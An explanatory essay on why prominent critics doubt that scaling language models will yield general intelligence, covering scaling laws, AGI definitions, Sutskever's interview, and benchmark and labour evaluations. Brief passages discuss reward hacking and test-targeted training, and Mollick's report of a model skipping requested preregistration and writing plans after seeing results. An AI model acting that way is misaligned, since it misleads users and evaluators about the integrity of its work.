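# Why leading critics say that scaling language models will not produce general intelligence

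## What scaling means, and three claims its critics make

Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power while keeping the training method much the same. Since about 2020, companies have applied it mainly to language models. These are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

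Several prominent people argue that scaling will not turn language models into general intelligence. They include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta; François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests; and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. But some object to one stage of training and others to the whole method, and they do not all mean the same thing by general intelligence.

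### How developers make a current system

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of mostly human-written text and split it into tokens. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that comes next, then slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it, also called parameters) to raise that token's probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the training data for one such model, Chinchilla. A large web collection supplied 45% of the text and books supplied 30%, with more web pages, news, code and Wikipedia making up the rest. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered only part of the book collection.

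A pretrained model continues text, but its continuation of a question may not be a good answer. So developers train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to get more reward. Much recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers to tasks such as mathematics problems and code with tests. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program checks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the industry calls them reasoning models.

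Researchers disagree about how much the later stage contributes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay from OpenAI, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats pretraining as the step that creates the intelligence. In his view, prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning then draw out the pretrained model's latent abilities. Other researchers think reinforcement learning does more than that.

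Once developers release the model, its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still adapt within a conversation. If someone defines an invented word and uses it twice, the model can usually use it too. Researchers call this in-context learning, and GPT-3, released in 2020, made it widely known. The adaptation lasts only as long as the text remains in the model's input. Products that appear to remember their users generally rely on the harness, the software around the model, to save notes and add them to a later prompt. The present recipe is pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, with weights fixed at deployment.

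### What the scaling laws measure

Developers track pretraining by its loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. They average this over a large sample of text. The loss is zero when the model gave the correct token a probability of one, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

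Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls along smooth curves as the model, the data and the computing power grow. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to check this advice and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

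They summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which remains because no model could predict human text perfectly. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the last is the loss added because its training data is finite. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

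Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model term is therefore 0.083 and the data term 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to 1.81. Another tenfold increase in both brings it to 1.75. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so each of these steps multiplies the compute by a hundred. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06.

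The constants needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The published fit described those points badly. Much of the error came from rounding the exponents, and the rest arose because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The new fit has a higher floor, 1.82, and a larger exponent on data, 0.37.

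| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The correction does not change the main advice, and it removes an inconsistency. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods. The new ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a further check based on the same figure, also supports growing parameters and data equally, and it supports the replication's finding that the original error range was far too narrow.

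With either set of constants, scaling keeps bringing gains, but they shrink because the exponents are small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that large multiples of compute can reduce loss only modestly. The curve also helps locate the argument with the critics. Scaling moves a model along the curve, while a method that learned more from each token would change it. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves urged later work to raise the exponents.

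A model can have a lower loss without being generally intelligent, or even being right more often. Suppose two models each make ten yes-or-no predictions. The first is right nine times, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6 each time, but on its one mistake it gives the correct answer only 0.01. Its average loss is 0.92. The second is right eight times, also at 0.6, but gives the correct answer 0.3 on both of its mistakes. Its average loss is 0.65, which is better than the first model's even though it is less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues more generally that selecting models by this kind of measure does not always favour the more accurate one. Averages over a large body of ordinary text are less fragile than this toy example, but they measure how well a system predicts text, which leaves open whether it can run a laboratory or learn a trade.

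### Three claims of rising strength

The mildest claim is that more pretraining will not be enough. Someone who holds it can still expect language models to reach general intelligence if developers add other kinds of training. Reports that pretraining had stalled spread in late 2024, and the first large releases of 2025 seemed to confirm them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in October 2025, recounts how GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed, and how GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, as estimated by the research organisation Epoch AI. The article also gives practical reasons for the pause in scaling, which would make it weak evidence that pretraining has reached its limits. A run on the expected scale would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and reinforcement learning had become a more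 efficient way to turn computing into performance.

A stronger claim is that current training methods, pretraining and reinforcement learning, will not produce general intelligence at any scale without a new learning principle. Sutskever, who describes the field as returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, points to how poorly models generalize to cases unlike those in their training. Patel points to their lack of continual learning, the lasting gain of knowledge and skill after deployment. Both deny that more of the same training will supply the missing ability, though they could still accept language models as a component of a generally intelligent system.

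The strongest claim is that language models are the wrong starting point. Sutton would have a system learn from the consequences of its own actions from the start. LeCun would begin with a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, and train it largely on sensory data such as video. If they are right, a language model is a poor base even for a system that adds a new learning method.

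A critic who holds a stronger claim must also accept the milder ones, but the same evidence can support one claim and weaken another. Progress through reinforcement learning, for example, fits the view that pretraining alone was not enough but counts against the view that the whole recipe is running out. If a language model reached general intelligence with the help of a new method for continual learning, that would be consistent with Patel's position but would refute Sutton's. Asking whether a new model vindicates "the critics" is therefore of little use without specifying which claim is meant.

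### Four meanings of general intelligence

The meaning of general intelligence is as unsettled as the claims, with at least four meanings in use. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* maintained that current systems were not AGI (artificial general intelligence) but conceded that its author could not say exactly what they lacked. More than a year later, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter under his first name, reported a similar uncertainty in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*: the writer and academic Ethan Mollick had called a new model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

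By one definition, a system is generally intelligent if it can do every job that people do, or every job done at a computer, regardless of how it acquired the ability. A company could in principle build such a system by collecting data and creating practice tasks for one occupation after another, so this definition is the most favourable to the current approach.

Patel and Sutskever lean towards a different test, the ability to learn any job. A new employee arrives without most of the skills the job needs and learns them over weeks or months from instructions, mistakes and colleagues' comments. A system might pass this test even if it could do little on its first day, but one trained for a thousand occupations would fail if it could not learn the next one this way.

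Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, meaning how little practice and prior knowledge it needs to acquire a new skill. A high score reached after millions of practice problems is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. This resembles the test of the new employee but is stricter about how much practice and prior knowledge the system needs. A system that could learn any job given a century of simulated practice would be general without being efficient.

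Sutton judges intelligence mainly by the ability to achieve goals in the world. By that standard, an animal that finds food and avoids predators in a changing environment is quite intelligent, even though it does no human job. A system that writes excellent answers has shown less intelligence than it appears to, unless it can also act, observe the result and adjust.

Some disagreements are smaller than they look because people are using different ones of these meanings. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work and a complaint that AI learns far less efficiently than a child can both be correct.

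### Where the recipe stands in December 2026

The largest American developers all released new models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon to between 10 and 18 November. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Zvi wrote in a newsletter that month that GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

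Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into that index because, it notes, individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years and then no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating a model's index value to its expected score, so that models from different years can be compared even if they never took the same unsaturated benchmark. An index value is meaningful only in comparison with others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

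Epoch AI finds that the best score on an index built from benchmarks has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models of September 2024, by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have gained 6. Its earlier analysis estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. The slower gains without reasoning support the mild claim, that pretraining alone was not enough, but they probably overstate the case because developers now release few of their strongest models without reasoning. Users of Fable 5.2, for instance, cannot switch reasoning off. The steady rise in the best score is harder to reconcile with the idea that the whole recipe has begun to reach its limits. Still, the index mostly measures what models can do when tested, and provides much less evidence about how efficiently they learn or whether they can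 learn a job.

The most direct evidence on pretraining comes from figures that OpenAI published in November. They are based on the perplexity of its base models, which have not yet had the later training that draws out their abilities. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. It measured these losses on part of its own code that it had held back from training. They cannot be compared with Chinchilla's, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

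GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1, and the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki associates 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with productive step-by-step reasoning, and 0.76 with a series of solutions to open problems in mathematics, which came after the company moved to that model. He adds that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level.

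In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi finds from the plotted values that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply during 2026. If the plot is sound, people who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI were describing something real, but those who concluded that it could bring no further gains were wrong. The fall cannot be clearly credited to scaling in the strict sense, because OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, without separating the two. If the research produced a better training method, that would fit Sutskever's emphasis on research.

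Zvi reports a concern that the plot's figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. One outside figure comes from Microsoft, which ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test with the same tokenizer and got 0.819. Microsoft described this as close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

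It is harder to say how a lower perplexity changes what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it misses the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the floor, which is the lowest perplexity a model could reach on this code. Pachocki expects progress on the metric to slow as models approach the floor, but he expects each small gain there to bring a larger leap in intelligence. If so, the shrinking steps in the Chinchilla example would be a poor guide to the size of the gains in ability. The evidence for this is a short series of models from one company, and Zvi objects that loss and mathematical skill may have improved together because everything was improving. Pachocki's forecast can be partly tested, because he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to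 0.70, though he writes that he does not know what they will be.

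## Sutskever's claim that models generalize far worse than people

Ilya Sutskever helped create the methods he now considers incomplete. He worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and on the GPT models, and he led the research behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he explained why he thinks more of the same training will not produce general intelligence. His central claim was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

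Sutskever's emphasis had changed since an earlier interview with Patel, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. That interview has a chapter headed "New ideas are overrated". By 2025 he was running Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he calls an "age of research" company, and complaining that the industry had more companies than ideas.

### A coding model that alternates between two bugs

Sutskever finds it confusing that models do very well on hard tests while, in his view, their effect on the economy lags far behind their scores. He gives the example of a person who uses a model to write a program and finds a bug. When the person asks the model to fix it, the model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the person points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and this can repeat several times.

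Sutskever offers two possible explanations without fully committing to either. One, which he calls whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, so they miss basic things even as they become more capable in other ways.

His other explanation concerns how developers choose training tasks. In pretraining they hardly have to choose, because they use all the text they can get. Reinforcement learning needs particular tasks with particular rewards, and Sutskever hears that every company has teams producing new ones. Those teams want the next model to look good on release, so they take ideas from the published tests, which he thinks happens inadvertently. Patel's gloss is that the real reward hackers are the researchers. (Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.)

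Training models with the tests in mind would explain their high scores, but it would do little harm if the skills carried over to ordinary work. Sutskever's explanation therefore also depends on models generalizing poorly. He suggests that together these could explain much of the gap between models' test scores and their performance in ordinary use, but he cites no measurement of that gap.

Patel sees two ways to respond. Developers could train models on a much wider range of tasks, so that they learn good judgement about a codebase, for example, as well as how to succeed in programming contests. Or they could look for a method that makes practice on one task improve performance on others. Developers now mostly take the first approach, but Sutskever wants the second.

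### The students with 10,000 and 100 hours of practice

Sutskever illustrates the claim with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. When Sutskever asks which will have the better career, Patel picks the second. Sutskever says models are like the first student but even more extreme, because developers gather every contest problem ever set, generate variations and train on all of them.

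The analogy works well as a warning about test scores. If two people reach the same level and one needed a hundredth of the practice, that person probably has more general ability. But the analogy does not show that the long practice did any damage, so it doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning narrows models. It also leaves open whether a developer could get round the problem by giving a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours in every field that matters, which no human student could do.

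Patel asks what the quicker student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever says only that such students have "it", which he doesn't explain, and that he knew one as an undergraduate. The student also had some twenty years of earlier experience, and pretraining might be the model's equivalent. Sutskever agrees that pretraining resembles both childhood and evolution in some ways, but he thinks the differences are large. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but in his view knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. He grants that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but doubts that it explains how they learn mathematics or programming, because those skills are too recent.

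Patel separates two complaints. One is about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs. The other is that it is hard to teach a model what one wants, even with plenty of data. Sutskever's junior researchers, by contrast, learn by talking with him, reading his code and seeing how he thinks, and nobody has to design a graded curriculum for them.

A defender of current models could answer the first complaint by pointing to in-context learning, which is very efficient, but what a model learns this way does not last. Learning that changes a model's weights still takes far more examples than a person would need. Patel remarks that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Sutskever does not dispute this, but his claim is about how well people learn, which a comparison of the skills they already have does not measure.

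### Why a value function would help but not be enough

Sutskever talks at length about value functions, but they are not his proposed solution. A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from the present situation. In the simple form of reinforcement learning he describes, a model may take thousands of steps before it gives an answer, and it learns nothing until a grader has scored that answer.

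A value function, which estimates the chance of success partway through a task, could let a model learn before the task ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game is over. Suppose a model working on a proof estimates its chance of success at 60% when it chooses an approach and at 10% a thousand steps later. That drop is evidence against the approach, and training can use it immediately, even if the model never finishes the proof.

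Patel raises a difficulty from the paper on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A model can reason in so many ways that it may be hard to learn which half-finished attempts are promising, especially in programming, where a wrong idea often leads to a correction. Sutskever replies that this shows a lack of faith in deep learning. He says that the task may be difficult but there is nothing deep learning cannot do, and that he fully expects developers to use value functions if they do not already.

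So he sets no limit in principle on what neural networks can learn. He also says that a model can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. He still considers generalization the fundamental problem.

Sutskever gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, mostly without a teacher scoring each manoeuvre, because the teenager can already sense when the driving is going badly. He also recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did well on puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests from this case that emotions, which evolution built in, may shape the human value function, a person's sense of how well things are going. He says pretraining might give models something similar, but he is not sure.

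Sutskever is impressed by how robust the human value function is. Apart from exceptions such as addiction, it keeps giving people useful guidance in new situations. A value function trained on mathematics problems might be accurate on mathematics but useless elsewhere. If so, adding one to current training methods would speed up learning on familiar tasks, but models would still generalize far worse than people.

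### What a hundredfold increase in scale would change

Sutskever calls the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas to see what worked, and the years from roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. More data and computing power reliably gave a better model, while nobody could promise that a group of researchers would discover anything. As a result, he says, everyone started to do the same thing.

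He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". Pretraining will eventually run out of data. He believes a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but would not transform everything.

This claim is milder than the phrase "the end of scaling" suggests. In the same conversation, Sutskever says that Google's Gemini team seems to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He also says that companies have moved on to scaling reinforcement learning, and that he has read on Twitter that they now use more computing power for it than for pretraining. He complains that models learn relatively little from each long attempt at a problem, so there may be more productive ways to use the same machines.

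Sutskever said at one point in the interview that current work would "go some distance and then peter out". Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified on X that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The Decoder described this as walking back his comments. He withdrew the suggestion of a stall but kept the claim that models lack an important ability.

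The hundredfold claim is hard to test because Sutskever does not say what would count as a transformation. The scaling laws do not settle it either, since they predict a larger model's loss, not what it could do. OpenAI puts more trust in loss figures. In November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

OpenAI's improvement on that measure during 2026 is consistent with Sutskever's view, since he never said that pretraining was finished. It is also weak evidence on generalization, because the held-back code can still closely resemble the training data, and Sutskever's claim is about cases unlike the training data. The solutions to open mathematics problems that accompanied OpenAI's lower perplexity are better evidence against him, since nobody could have trained a model on answers that did not exist. However,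 developers have given models enormous amounts of practice in mathematics, and the student with 10,000 hours of practice might also solve an open problem.

Patel also doubts that research can do without scale. Sutskever points out that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replies that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power. He asks how SSI, if it has fifty ideas, will know which one is the next transformer. Sutskever answers that SSI has enough computing power to convince itself and others that its approach is right. He adds that larger companies use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

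Sutskever's later conduct supports part of Patel's point. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced in a press release on its partnership with SSI that its systems would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). In the release, Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with his statement to Patel that the best system would still need a great deal of computing power. He objects to scaling a method that lacks something important, but he is willing to scale a better one.

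### A mind that can learn every job

Sutskever also thinks the industry has been pursuing the wrong goal. He argues that the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else. People wanted a system that could do everything, and pretraining seemed to offer one because more of it made a model better at nearly all tasks at once. Together, the idea of AGI and the success of pretraining led people to imagine a finished mind that already has every skill.

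By that standard, Sutskever says, "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they acquire as needed through continual learning. He would rather build something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, a very able and eager student who does not know much yet. Its developers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel contrasts this with OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that can do every job. He suggests that Sutskever means a mind that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agrees.

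Patel points out that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined model might become superintelligent in practice even if it never improved its own learning method. Sutskever thinks very rapid economic growth is possible in that case, but he expects different companies to specialise, because each would have invested heavily in becoming excellent at something. Patel objects that one company with such a learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever calls this a valid argument but says that his strong intuition is against it, without giving a further reason.

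### The learning principle he does not disclose

When Patel asks how developers could give machines this ability, Sutskever says that he has many opinions but cannot discuss them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He believes that some principle of machine learning explains how people generalize, and that people are proof that it can be done.

People prove that learning of this kind is possible, but not that Sutskever has found the principle behind it or that it would run on affordable computers. He acknowledges that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could be an obstacle. Outsiders cannot compare his idea with the alternatives because his company has not published it. If it published a method, it could show how much practice the method needed to learn an unfamiliar task, and others could check whether additional ordinary training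 did as well. Commercial secrecy is a sufficient reason not to publish, but the company could stay silent whether or not it had made a great discovery.

Little had changed by the second half of 2026. NVIDIA said it had obtained "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded" research before investing. Its decision to invest after seeing the research is some evidence in SSI's favour, although NVIDIA also sells the systems that SSI will use. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported unconfirmed rumours of a model that updates its weights while in use, and noted that Sutskever remained silent.

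Without the principle, Sutskever's diagnosis has to be judged on its own, and developers have a serious answer to it. They can keep widening the range of training tasks until few important ones are left out. Poor generalization would then raise the cost of development without stopping it. The best reply on Sutskever's behalf is that much of any job is particular to one workplace and changes over time, so no developer could list it all in advance. Users' experience gives this reply some support. In December 2026, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than earlier models but had become less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion of one model, and it does not identify the cause.

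### Five to twenty years

Sutskever estimates that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, is "like 5 to 20" years away, which means between 2030 and 2045 counting from the interview. He does not explain how he arrived at the range, and it could not be extrapolated from a trend because it depends on a discovery.

Sutskever's forecast is not especially sceptical. A year later, Patel (2026) brought together two forecasters in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, well inside Sutskever's range. The three men are predicting somewhat different things, but Sutskever disagrees with the optimists more about the method than about the date.

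Sutskever does not expect companies that stay with the present approach to fail commercially. When Patel asks whether stalling would mean earning no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars, Sutskever replies that even stalled companies could have "a stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits, because their products would be so alike that they would have to work hard to distinguish themselves. Large sales of language models therefore don't count against his claim, but a system built with the present approach would if it could learn unfamiliar jobs with about as much practice as a person needs.

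Sutskever's most recent substantial statement does not revise his forecast. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of leading AI companies about the risk that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond human control. He commented that future AI will be "extraordinarily powerful compared to anything that exists today" and that "the problem statement is real", but he did not say which method would produce it. The automated research that the letter describes could shorten his timeline without refuting his diagnosis, because models that generalize poorly might still be good enough at AI research to help find the principle they lack.

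## Strong test scores and unreliable work

Most of the critics, like Sutskever, start from the gap between language models' test scores and how well the models work in practice. The models solve very hard problems but fail at jobs that look easier or only take longer. Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged".

By late 2026, Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Fable 5.2's failures were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. He asked the model to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, gather data and write a paper. It estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the design was clever and the draft was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every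 criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model also failed to preregister the study as he had asked, and wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows a sharper contrast. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. One user he quotes finished a mathematics project with it after two months of work with another model. Every, a company of 30 people, tried it on their own writing, design and coding. Nobody there switched back to it, and they found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on its 206 professional tasks but calls it bad at software engineering.

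### Four possible causes

Developers may have trained models with the tests in mind, as Sutskever suspects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance test. If such training is the main reason models score well but work unreliably, they should do much worse on a new test of the same skill that developers haven't prepared them for.

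The tests may be flawed. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training data, because a model can then score well by recalling them. If a model did this, rewording the questions or writing new ones should lower its score. A test can also reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and only a person who checks individual answers is likely to notice.

The tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, are bug reports from public software projects, so the reports and the accepted fixes were online for models to train on. In 2024 OpenAI hired programmers to screen a large sample of the tasks and discarded about two-thirds of them, mostly because the tests could reject correct solutions or because the report was too vague. It built a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, from tasks that passed, but the screening could not remove the published fixes from models' training data.

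Models may instead make small mistakes at a steady rate, with long tasks giving them more chances to make one. If so, the success rate should fall smoothly as tasks get longer. Tasks of equal length should have similar success rates, and a model that fails a task should often succeed on another attempt.

If poor generalization is the cause, failures should depend on how unfamiliar a task is, regardless of its length. A model would fail repeatedly at the same task, and training on related tasks would help little. This is hard for outsiders to test because they rarely know which tasks a model was trained on. Poor generalization and training aimed at tests can also both contribute, as in Sutskever's account.

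### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, the chance is p^n, where p is the success rate per step and n is the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
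| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that looks nearly perfect on single steps can therefore be useless on a long project. Developers also benefit from the same arithmetic, because cutting the error rate to one-tenth lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long with the same overall success. That improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps, where the score would rise only from 99% to 99.9%.

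The assumption that any mistake ruins the result is too strong. Programmers make mistakes constantly and fix most of them. If the agent in the example noticed and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps would do lasting damage, and it would finish the 100-step task 90% of the time. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate from token to token depends on a similar assumption.

OpenAI now publishes some figures on consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt, a pattern that accumulating errors would produce. If the model always got some questions right and always got others wrong because it lacked an ability they required,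 its accuracy per attempt would be nearer 62.5%.

### METR's time horizons

Data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, help to separate these patterns. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, in human working time, at which its curve predicts those success rates. They measure how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

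METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person just under an hour, and an 80% chance on tasks that take about 15 minutes. A customer who needs reliable work can therefore hand over only much shorter tasks than the 50% figure suggests. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3, and METR found a similar trend at the 80% level. It attributed the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

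In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the earlier error ranges. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best measured horizon had risen from under two hours to the limit of what the tasks could measure in little more than a year.

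METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives evidence against accumulating errors as the whole explanation. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at a constant rate, it would succeed 63% of the time on a 90-minute task and 40% of the time on a three-hour one. METR usually runs each task six times, so fewer than 7% of the tasks should then have shown only successes and no more than about 5% only failures. Something other than length decided most of the results, though METR notes that tasks are sometimes broken, which would explain some of the consistent failures.

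METR warns against reading a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions and clear success criteria that a program can check. The people it timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or an outside contractor two hours. Someone who knew the project would often need less. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

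Software tasks may also suit the models unusually well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

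### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. A typical project took its freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

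The best agent passed only 2.5% of projects when the index launched. Scale Labs found amateur-quality work in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work in 35.7%, and a project could have more than one fault. Most of these faults have little to do with an agent losing track partway through a long task.

Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the test conditions also became more generous. The budget per project rose from $30 in the launch tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the new tests allowed up to 24 hours per run. The harness also gained a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Some of the gain may therefore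 come from better use of abilities the models already had.

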